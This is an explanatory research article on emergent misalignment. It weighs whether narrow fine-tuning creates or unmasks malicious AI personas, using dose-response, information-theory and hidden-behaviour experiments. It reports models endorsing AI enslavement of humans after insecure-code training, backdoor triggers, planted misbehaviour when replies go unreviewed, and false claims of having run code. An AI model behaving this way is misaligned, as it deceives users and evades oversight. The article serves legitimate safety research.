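# Dose-response, hysteresis and reversibility as tests of whether an AI disposition was created or unmasked

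## What it means for a disposition to be created or unmasked

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A large language model may tend to flatter its users, for example, or to refuse requests for help with a crime. These tendencies can change, and a model sometimes begins to act on different values after further training, a long conversation or a build-up of stored notes about a user. An exposure is the suspected cause of such a change. It may have created a disposition that the model did not have before, or it may have unmasked one that the model already had in latent form.

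Whether an exposure created a disposition or unmasked it affects what a developer should do next. If the exposure created the disposition, keeping that material away from the next model should prevent a repeat. If the exposure only unmasked it, a quite different exposure could bring out the same behaviour, and the cause lies in earlier training.

### The insecure-code experiment

The standard case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with some code, and the reply was code with a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

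It also changed in ways that were absent from the examples. When asked harmless questions unrelated to programming, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, as judged by a second language model, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate rose to about 50%. This effect, in which broad harmful behaviour appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, is called emergent misalignment.

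Betley and colleagues also trained control models, and neither training on secure code nor training a model to stop refusing harmful requests produced the broad misalignment. The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. The broad misalignment did not appear in this control either. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply on the assistant's part, not on the code alone.

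This result fits both readings. The six thousand short programs used in training contain nothing about enslaving humanity, so the model must have drawn that material from what it had learned earlier, which looks like unmasking. But the original model never gave such answers to these questions, and the trained model gave them a fifth of the time, so by any ordinary standard training created something new.

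### Weights, context and personas

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. The context is the text the model is given, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any stored memories the system inserts. Context affects the output but doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends with the conversation unless the system saves something. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, which affects every later conversation.

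As a shortcut, developers often train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the model's original weights fixed. Removing the adapter always restores the original model exactly, so this kind of reversal is not evidence that the disposition was shallow.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how models acquire personas through training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of writer and character. A persona is one such character and its traits. The model at this stage is called a base model. In post-training, the developer rewards helpful and harmless replies, which refines one persona, the Assistant that users talk to.

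On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such replies shifts the Assistant towards characters who would also say cruel things elsewhere. Writing vulnerable code on request is merely following instructions, so this view explains the teaching control without further assumptions.

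A capability is what a model is able to do, and almost any large model can write a villain's speech. Betley and colleagues used this capability in a second experiment, where they told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. The output was full of numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. Without that instruction, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to their questions, so it had the capability but not the disposition. The claim that "the persona was already there" is worth testing if it means that the model was already close to adopting the persona without being asked. If it means only that the model could adopt the persona, it is nearly always true and explains little.

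### A simple rule, and what it leaves out

One simple way to decide between the two explanations is to examine how the change appears and how it can be undone. The dose is the amount of exposure, such as the number of training examples or conversation turns. A dose-response curve plots the rate of the behaviour against the dose, and a threshold is a dose around which the rate rises steeply. Corrective training is further training that aims to undo the change. Reversibility is how fully the behaviour returns to its earlier level and how much corrective training this takes. Hysteresis, a term from physics, means that two models under the same present conditions behave differently because of what happened to them earlier.

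A sudden, easily reversed shift after a small dose of training suggests an unmasked persona, while a graded shift that survives corrective training suggests a new disposition. This is because training has to teach the model much less to select a character it can already produce than to build a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalizes this contrast between eliciting and teaching. The insecure-code case at first looks like unmasking, since 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

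But the rule allows only two possibilities, and the literature on emergent misalignment contains at least four. They differ in what was in the model before the exposure and which part of the mechanism the exposure changed.

### Four hypotheses

**A latent persona brought out.** The model learned a malicious character in pretraining, and fine-tuning made that character the default. OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. OpenAI trained the tool on the base model underneath GPT-4o, assuming that the important features had formed in pretraining. One feature became notably more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Adding the feature to the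 original model's activity produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers, almost to nothing in the insecure-code model and less completely in one fine-tuned to give bad legal information. The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also reports that misaligned reasoning models occasionally described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

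This is good evidence that a component from pretraining carries the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the whole disposition already existed, since fine-tuning could combine existing components into a new disposition. Marks and colleagues, who favour the persona account, warn that features formed in pretraining may be easier to interpret than features formed later, in which case researchers will mostly find the older ones. There may also be no single persona to bring out. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems.

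Perhaps the base model would always have produced such answers, post-training suppressed them, and fine-tuning on insecure code weakened that suppression. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues for this by comparing three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the post-trained model, and the post-trained model after fine-tuning on insecure code. Giordani measured the probability each version assigned to a reply in which an assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The post-trained model assigned the reply a much lower probability than the other two, which closely resembled each other.

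Emergent misalignment also occurs where there is no such restraint to remove, which is a problem for this hypothesis. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, which had never had post-training, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after insecure code but not after secure code. This result calls for caution because the base model answered every question with code. The experimenters had to place their questions inside a small web program, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to separate. Results from their control models also weigh against the hypothesis. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models mostly went on refusing such requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accordingly treats weakened refusal as a related but distinct failure. Restraint still seems to play some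 part, since when OpenAI trained its o3-mini model to give wrong answers, the effect was stronger in a version without refusal training.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Something in the model was already related to the outcome, but it could have been a persona or a thinly masked habit, so the finding fits both hypotheses.

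Fine-tuning can create a new link between a cue and an old persona. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. The fine-tuning may well have unmasked a malicious persona that dates from pretraining, but it created the persona's link to an arbitrary word. Milder versions are common. After fine-tuning on the "evil" number sequences, misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same format as the training examples, and asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template also raised their rate of misalignment. Misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training data is called conditional misalignment. It can mislead a simple test of reversibility, because a model can seem to have reverted when the investigator has only stopped supplying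 the cue.

**A new disposition** is a tendency that the model lacked in any form before the exposure built it. Clean examples are hard to find because a model learns everything partly in terms of what it already represents. One candidate, which Marks and colleagues take from earlier work by Berglund and others, is an invented assistant called Pangolin. The experimenters trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model was already familiar with German and with chatbots, but not with a German-speaking Pangolin. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about new kinds of AI character to training data, which makes sense only if training can add characters to the model's repertoire as well as select from those already there.

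More than one of these hypotheses can be true at once. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as both the "acquisition and activation" of dispositions. A fifth possibility is that fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to produce personas. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models rate items on a moral attitudes questionnaire from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its repeated answers in the same role also became less consistent, although a test of general knowledge found no detectable loss. But fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, to 48%, so much of the effect comes from fine-tuning itself. Without a benign control, an investigator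 could mistake this effect for a change of values.

### Making "already there" testable

Three of the four hypotheses hold that something was in the model before the exposure, so they need a criterion for what counts as being there. Requiring only that the model gave the behaviour a probability above zero is too weak, because nearly every behaviour would pass. The last step of a language model's computation assigns a nonzero probability even to many bizarre sequences of tokens (the word fragments in which it writes). A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ as a whole, so no one will ever see the model produce it.

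Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a stricter standard called accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They picture a model's behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in basins turn up under ordinary sampling, those in tails are rare but appear with enough sampling, and those behind barriers require the model to pass through a series of improbable intermediate steps. They call training elicitation if it makes basin or tail behaviour more common, and creation if it changes what the model can reach.

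The mathematics behind the picture is short. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x. If training favours some replies while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, the ideal result is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where R is the reward for the reply, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies what was there. Suppose a malicious reply starts out 10,000 times less likely than a polite one. It draws level once its advantage in reward, divided by β, reaches about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. A reply that hardly anyone had observed can therefore become common through reweighting alone, and it will look new to anyone who sampled too little beforehand. For the reply at 10⁻²⁰⁰ the same calculation gives about 460, and the idea of reweighting has stopped being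 useful.

Whether a behaviour counts as present therefore depends on the size of the budget. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 replies, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing it, while 100 samples have a 1% chance. A baseline of "0%" from 300 samples is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of misaligned answers of about 1%. Li and Liu stress that what is accessible depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the budget, so a claim that a behaviour was "already there" is incomplete until it specifies all four.

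They wrote about capabilities, and dispositions need a further condition, because one nasty reply in 10,000 may be a slip rather than part of a pattern. To show that a latent disposition was within reach, an investigator would have to find the pattern in the unexposed model. For instance, a short neutral prompt might lead the model to answer many unrelated questions in the same malicious character. A prompt that describes the villain would not count, because it supplies the character that the investigator is trying to show was already there.

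### Tests that supply what they test for

Philosophers faced a general form of this problem when they tried to define dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest definition, on which a thing has a disposition if and only if it would respond in the right way under the right conditions. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. This definition has two well-known kinds of counterexample. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird pointed to masks. A fragile glass in thick packing would survive a blow but is still fragile, because the packing prevents the breaking without changing the glass. C. B. Martin described an electro-fink, a machine attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live when it senses that a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire will find a current, although the wire was dead until the test.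 David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), calls the wire's lack of the disposition finkish, meaning that the test itself would end it.

Fine-tuning can act as an electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live when someone tests it. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model has a malicious persona, trains it on a few thousand bad examples to draw the persona out, and finds one. The training may have unmasked a persona the model already had or created a new one, and the investigator would observe the same behaviour either way. Lewis's remedy was to ask how the thing would respond if it kept its current internal properties throughout the test. A language model's internal properties are its weights, so a test that only varies the prompt meets his condition, but one that retrains the model does not.

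Masks and finks can also be hard to tell apart from outside. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, gives the example of an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. A fast-acting drug that makes him placid temporarily removes his irascibility, whereas biting his tongue only hides it. A post-trained model that politely answers every question could be in either condition, and the weakened-restraint hypothesis requires that the disposition is still there but hidden.

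In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek disputes the usual verdict on the wire. He grants that the wire may be dead but maintains that it is disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine can change this kind of wire and not others. By the same distinction, GPT-4o was not malicious before anyone fine-tuned it, but it was the kind of model that training on 6,000 pieces of bad code would turn malicious. Weaker models given similar training mostly did not become malicious.

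## What each explanation predicts about the dose

If GPT-4o already had a malicious persona and the insecure-code training only had to select it, a few dozen of the 6,000 examples might have been enough. If training had to build the persona, the amount of training needed should depend on how much there was to build. Two theories make these expectations quantitative. One is about how much evidence it takes to make a model adopt one persona over others, and the other is about how much information a model absorbs when it learns. Both count against treating a sudden jump as the distinguishing sign of unmasking.

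### Evidence for a persona

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context, which is called in-context learning. A model that reads fifty answers in the voice of a narcissist will tend to give the fifty-first in the same voice. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats this as Bayesian inference. The model starts with some probability for each persona, and every example raises the probability of the personas that fit it. The paper calls these probabilities beliefs but estimates them from the model's answers, so the term doesn't imply anything about what the model thinks.

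Their theory sets one persona against everything else the model might do. The odds of the persona are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, and on a logarithmic scale this multiplication becomes addition:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of examples in the context.
- b is the log-odds before the model has seen any examples. It is strongly negative for a persona that the model hardly ever adopts.
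- γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence that examples provide.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their force.
- m is the strength of any steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and a is the effect of one unit of steering on the log-odds.

The last term comes from adding up the evidence each example provides. If every example fits the persona and none fits the alternative, an ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from each one, so the total would grow in proportion to N. In earlier studies of in-context learning, however, language models gained less from each successive example, with the benefit of the Nth shrinking roughly as A/N^α, where A is a constant. Summing these benefits over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α). When α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide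 only twice the evidence.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −6 + √N, and the probability of the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The table also includes a less expected persona, with b = −12.

| Examples in context | Probability if b = −6 | Probability if b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 36 | 50% | 0.2% |
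| 64 | 88% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 12% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 196 | 99.97% | 88% |

The evidence in this case builds up gradually, and its growth even slows. The steep rise comes only from converting log-odds into a probability, because the probability hardly changes while the log-odds are far below zero and changes quickly as they pass through it. An observer who watched only the answers would see little change for a dozen examples and then a rapid switch to the persona.

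Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The crossover comes at 36 examples for the first persona and 144 for the second, so with α = 0.5, doubling the initial deficit quadruples the dose needed to reach it. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds would lower the first persona's crossover from 36 examples to 9.

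The less expected persona has the steeper curve on the logarithmic dose axis that researchers often use. It goes from 12% to 88% with a twofold increase in dose, from 100 examples to 196, while the first persona needs a fourfold increase, from 16 to 64. When there is no steering, the slope of the log-odds at the crossover, measured against the natural logarithm of the dose, is (1−α) times the size of b. A more abrupt curve is therefore a sign that the persona was initially less expected, rather than close to the surface.

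The threshold's position is also ambiguous. A persona with b = −12 also crosses over at 36 examples if each example provides twice as much evidence (γ = 2). An investigator would need the whole curve to distinguish this case from the first, because the probability would be 2% at 16 examples and 98% at 64.

The formula also covers the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens a restraint imposed by post-training. Under this hypothesis, post-training lowered b. If b was −2 in the base model and −6 in the finished assistant, the base model would cross over after 4 examples and the assistant after 36. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the base model crosses over after fewer examples, so testing it requires a curve from the base model as well as the assistant.

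### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each tied to one persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was yes to half the questions and no to the rest, so a model could not match it by always agreeing. The experimenters put up to 128 answered questions in the context, steered the model with varying strength, and recorded the probability of the persona's answer to a new question.

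They fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was 0.97 for the crossover points. The formula did about as well on Google's Gemma-2-9B but was somewhat less accurate about the crossover on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B (0.91). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples, which could mean either that the starting probability was higher or that each example provided stronger evidence.

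The fit breaks down when the steering is too strong. Answers then approach a 50/50 split, even with many examples in the context. In some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

These are good results for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but they don't establish that the personas were latent in the model. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the behaviour they were explaining, not from a separate measurement of the model before exposure. Their held-out data came from the same personas at other steering strengths, so the correlations don't show that anyone could predict a new persona's threshold without first measuring part of its curve.

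A further experiment shows that the shape of the curve proves little. The experimenters switched the positive, neutral and negative labels on financial sentences, and the model had to learn the new scheme from examples. It needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas, yet the same formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. An arbitrary relabelling is not a latent persona, but the model presumably had a concept of swapping labels and could build the rule from that.

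The theory also assumes that the model acquired its concepts in pretraining. If a concept is missing, no number of examples can raise its probability, and the curve should stay flat, but fine-tuning might add the concept. So the formula predicts what unmasking should look like but makes no prediction about creation. It also compares only one persona with its alternative, so it cannot represent the damage to the whole repertoire of personas that Costa and Vicente propose. They think this damage may occur together with a shift towards a darker character.

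Bigelow and colleagues did not test whether the formula extends from context to fine-tuning, but the extension is natural if each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, as the persona account holds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support. It found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. Bad medical advice and bad code together are better evidence of a bad character than the same amount of bad code alone, which might only reflect incompetence at programming. But a collection of separate bad habits could also become broader in this way, if a few examples were enough to teach each one. The study has more direct evidence for a shared persona: four unrelated domains had a common pattern of internal activity in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking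 this pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and injecting it into the original model produced misalignment.

### Counting the information that training adds

If varied examples are worth more than repetitive ones, the number of examples is a crude measure of dose. The bit, from information theory, is a finer unit. Measured in bits, a model's loss on an example is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the correct reply. The loss is 1 bit when that probability is 1/2 and 5 bits when it is 1/32.

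*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway, Hailey Joren, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike, uses the loss to define how much a model has absorbed from a training set:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ is the prompt in the ith of n training examples, and yᵢ is the correct reply. The model's weights after the first i − 1 examples are θᵢ₋₁, so ℓ is the loss on an example the model has not yet trained on. The final weights are θ*, and L_test is their average loss on new examples of the same kind.

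The paper explains the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of prompts and replies, and Bob has only the prompts. Alice wants Bob to have her trained model, but its weights would make an enormous message. She instead sends the replies one at a time, using the current model's predictions to compress them. After each reply, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The lower the probability the model assigned to a reply, the more bits the reply takes to send. The first term of the formula is the length of the whole message. The second term subtracts the part of that length that encodes detail even the final model could not have predicted. The remainder is what the model learned from the message about future examples.

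Two training runs of 1,000 examples could both start at a loss of 5 bits per example and end at 1 bit. In the first run, the loss is 5 bits for three examples and then drops to 1. The message takes 3 × 5 + 997 × 1 = 1,012 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 1 leaves an EDL of 12 bits. In the second run, the loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples and averages 3 bits. The message takes 3,000 bits, and subtracting the same 1,000 leaves an EDL of 2,000 bits. The second model absorbed over 160 times as much information to reach the same loss.

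The formula counts only improvement on new examples, so memorizing does not raise the EDL. Data with the replies shuffled at random among the prompts is therefore a useful control, since a model may memorize the whole set but its EDL should be near zero. A lower learning rate does raise the EDL, because the model changes less after each example and the loss takes longer to fall. This can make an old disposition look newly taught, so EDLs are comparable only between runs with the same settings.

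### When one example is enough

A single example can change a model's behaviour a great deal when the model already has the right rule. Donoway and her co-authors call this hypothesis collapse. Suppose a model has eight equally likely rules, and each gives a different answer to a certain prompt. The correct answer has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits, and seeing it eliminates seven of the rules. If the remaining rule predicts every later answer perfectly, the EDL stays at 3 bits however long training continues. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows the model which kind of reply is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic.

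The same reasoning limits the number of bits needed to select a persona. If the persona starts with probability p, a perfect Bayesian learner gives the whole set of replies at least p times the probability that the persona gives them. Encoding the replies with the learner's probabilities therefore takes at most log₂(1/p) more bits than encoding them with the persona's. This limit is about 9 bits when b = −6 and about 17 when b = −12. Real models learn less efficiently, which is why the belief formula needs α, but even several times 17 bits is far less than 2,000.

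A new disposition can take just as few bits, though, if it can be described briefly in terms of what the model already has. Tying a persona to a trigger word, as Betley and colleagues did, means picking one word from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. That takes about 17 bits, the same as unmasking the very unlikely persona above, so the number of bits would not show that the link was new. A small number of bits means that the model already had most of the parts, but not necessarily that it had already put them together.

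### Why teaching can also produce a jump

Teaching often has to convey many separate things, and the paper models this with the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons. If a disposition has 100 parts, each training example covers one part at random, and a single example is enough to learn a part, then learning all 100 takes 519 examples on average. New parts come quickly at first, but later most examples repeat parts the model has already learned.

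If the behaviour appears only once every part is in place, the dose-response curve has a sharp threshold. The chance that all the parts are in place is below 1% after 300 examples, about half after 500, and above 90% after 700. It climbs from 12% to 88% between roughly 385 and 665 examples, less than a doubling of the dose. The persona with b = −6 needed a fourfold increase to cover the same range. In this comparison the taught disposition has the more sudden onset, although training built it one piece at a time.

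The amount of information still differs. If knowing a part saves 4 bits whenever that part comes up, the total EDL approaches 100 × 4 = 400 bits. With K parts and a saving of Δ bits for each, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

Dividing by n gives the information absorbed per example, and its trend is the paper's most distinctive prediction. For selection, the table uses the earlier run in which the loss fell by 4 bits after three examples, to keep the total at 12 bits.

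| Size of training set | Bits per example, selecting a rule | Bits per example, teaching 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 180 | 0.07 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

When training selects something the model already has, each additional example contributes less than the one before. When training teaches the model something new, the yield per example rises at first, because learning from one example does little to help the model predict the next until it has covered a fair share of the parts. The yield peaks at about 1.8 examples per part. Seeing this pattern requires training the model afresh on sets of several sizes and calculating the EDL for each.

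The early part of such a curve can mislead. Most tasks have a format, such as opening every reply with the same phrase, as well as content, and a model learns the format from a handful of examples. When training teaches something new, the yield per example may therefore drop at first, as it does in elicitation, and rise only when the model begins to learn the content. Someone who stopped after a few dozen examples would wrongly conclude that the disposition had been there all along. To avoid this, the paper recommends scoring only the words that carry the answer. This is harder for a disposition than for arithmetic, because cruelty or evasiveness may show in the tone of a whole reply.

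Donoway and her co-authors present these toy models as illustrations, each isolating one effect that real training mixes with others. The number of parts in a disposition is also unknown in advance. A disposition with three parts instead of 100 would take about 12 bits to teach and would look exactly like the selection column.

### What the experiments found

Experiments on real models support this difference in scale. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) limited the information that training could add by letting it change only a few randomly chosen weights. With just 10 to 100 trainable weights, models recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If a model scores 20% before full fine-tuning and 80% after it, recovering half the gap means scoring 50%. Thousands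 to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95% of the gap. So few weights cannot hold much of a new skill, so the most likely explanation is that training them gave access to a skill the model already had.

Performance rose with the number of trained weights along a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the belief formula produces. Again, the shape is not specific to elicitation. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) restricted an image classifier with 11 million weights in a similar way, so that training could vary only a small number of underlying quantities. Training went abruptly from failing to succeeding at about 6,000 quantities for a task with ten kinds of image and at about 10,750 for a task with a hundred.

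*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) directly compared eliciting a capability with teaching one by measuring EDL in several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the capability, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

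The most persuasive result comes from an intervention that Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike describe in their preview of this experimental work. They chose a task that a model would have had to learn from scratch and first taught the model the underlying skill, for example multiplication written with the usual symbols. Training on the original task then behaved like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This supports a causal reading, since the experimenters supplied the prior knowledge. When they shuffled the labels, the EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

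They also report how much information a LoRA adapter can absorb before it does noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which is of the same order as the teaching limit. However, that study measured how many facts a model can store, not when an adapter falls behind full fine-tuning.

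Because of these limits, a tester who counts weights instead of bits has a much narrower margin for error. On the elicitation figures, the run that absorbed 12 bits would need between 120 and 1,200 trainable weights. On the teaching figure, the run that absorbed 2,000 bits would need at most 2,000 weights. The runs differ by a factor of over 160 in information, but only by a factor of about 2 to 17 in weights.

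### From capabilities to behaviour

All of these experiments measured capabilities on the task the model was trained on, whereas emergent misalignment appears on questions far from that task. EDL compares the training examples with new examples of the same kind, so for the insecure-code models it would measure what they learned about insecure code. It would not measure how they answer questions about ruling the world, because the test examples include no such questions.

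The paper's general result about rare cases makes the problem worse. A rule that saves 4 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.04 bits. If training on insecure code produced an EDL of 2,000 bits, nearly all of them could reflect programming habits, and only about 10 might be responsible for the change of character. The total would then look like evidence of teaching even if the model had only selected an existing persona.

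One way round this is to train directly on the behaviour and see how easily the model takes it up. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights. A second language model scores the replies to new prompts, and dividing this score by the score after unrestricted training shows how much of the behaviour the restricted training recovered.

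For their first test, the experimenters trained five versions of the model Qwen3-8B to misbehave when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. Each misbehaved in one way, such as leaving out an obvious danger, and each had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the models from their controls. When the experimenters fine-tuned 5% of the weights in both on examples of the hidden behaviour, the model that already had it showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. Retraining can act as an electro-fink, creating the disposition it is meant to test for, but the control received the same training, so the training alone cannot explain the difference.

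The method also identified a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that trigger these claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's weights recovered 64% of the full effect for the false claims and 0% for each of the other two behaviours.

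Comparisons between behaviours need care because some are harder to learn than others. One of the five planted behaviours was laziness, in which the model completes only part of a list of tasks, and even the model that already had it struggled to relearn it with 5% of its weights. Comparing two models on the same behaviour avoids this problem. The result also depends heavily on the fraction of weights trained. With too few, no model learns anything, and with all of them, the controls catch up. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%, but it varied. In one experiment 5% was enough to bring out expressions of distress in Google's Gemma3-27b-it, and in another the model needed 15% to 25%. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

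A third set of tests was more relevant to values that show up far from the training task. The experimenters took seven models with behaviours planted by other researchers and fine-tuned them on examples that were only related to those behaviours. For instance, one model had learned to express scepticism about AI legislation, and its examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful models. All seven still learned more readily than the original model, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights were trainable. But these examples were much more closely related to the planted behaviours than insecure code is to the enslavement of humanity, and Kane and colleagues leave open how similar the examples have to be for the method to work.

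## Measuring the dose-response curve

The main result of the insecure-code experiment compares GPT-4o before training with GPT-4o after 6,000 examples. Two points can't show where the change began or how steep it was. Drawing the curve takes a series of measurements, and several ordinary choices about how to make them can make a gradual change look like a jump, or the reverse.

### Choosing the unit of dose

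Researchers most often measure the dose in training examples or training steps. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after processing a batch of examples, so comparing the two counts requires knowing the batch size. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used batches of 128, so 1,000 examples took about 8 steps. Costa and Vicente used batches of 4 for their insecure-code models, so 1,000 examples took 250 steps.

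The dose can also be the share of bad examples in a training set of fixed size. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* held the total at 6,000 examples, and broad misalignment set in somewhere between 25% and 75% bad data. Raising the share of bad examples also removes good ones, so a threshold of 25% is not equivalent to a threshold of 1,500 bad examples. If examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, a model trained on 1,500 bad answers and 4,500 good ones has much more evidence for the ordinary Assistant than a model trained on the 1,500 bad answers alone.

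The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code and compared it with a control trained on secure code. At the default learning rate, the two differed by 2.38 points on a ten-point scale of alignment. At 3% of the default rate, they differed by only 0.56 points, although the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. If dose were measured by the number of examples, it would have been the same at both rates. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so we can't tell from this result whether a low rate prevents the change or only delays it.

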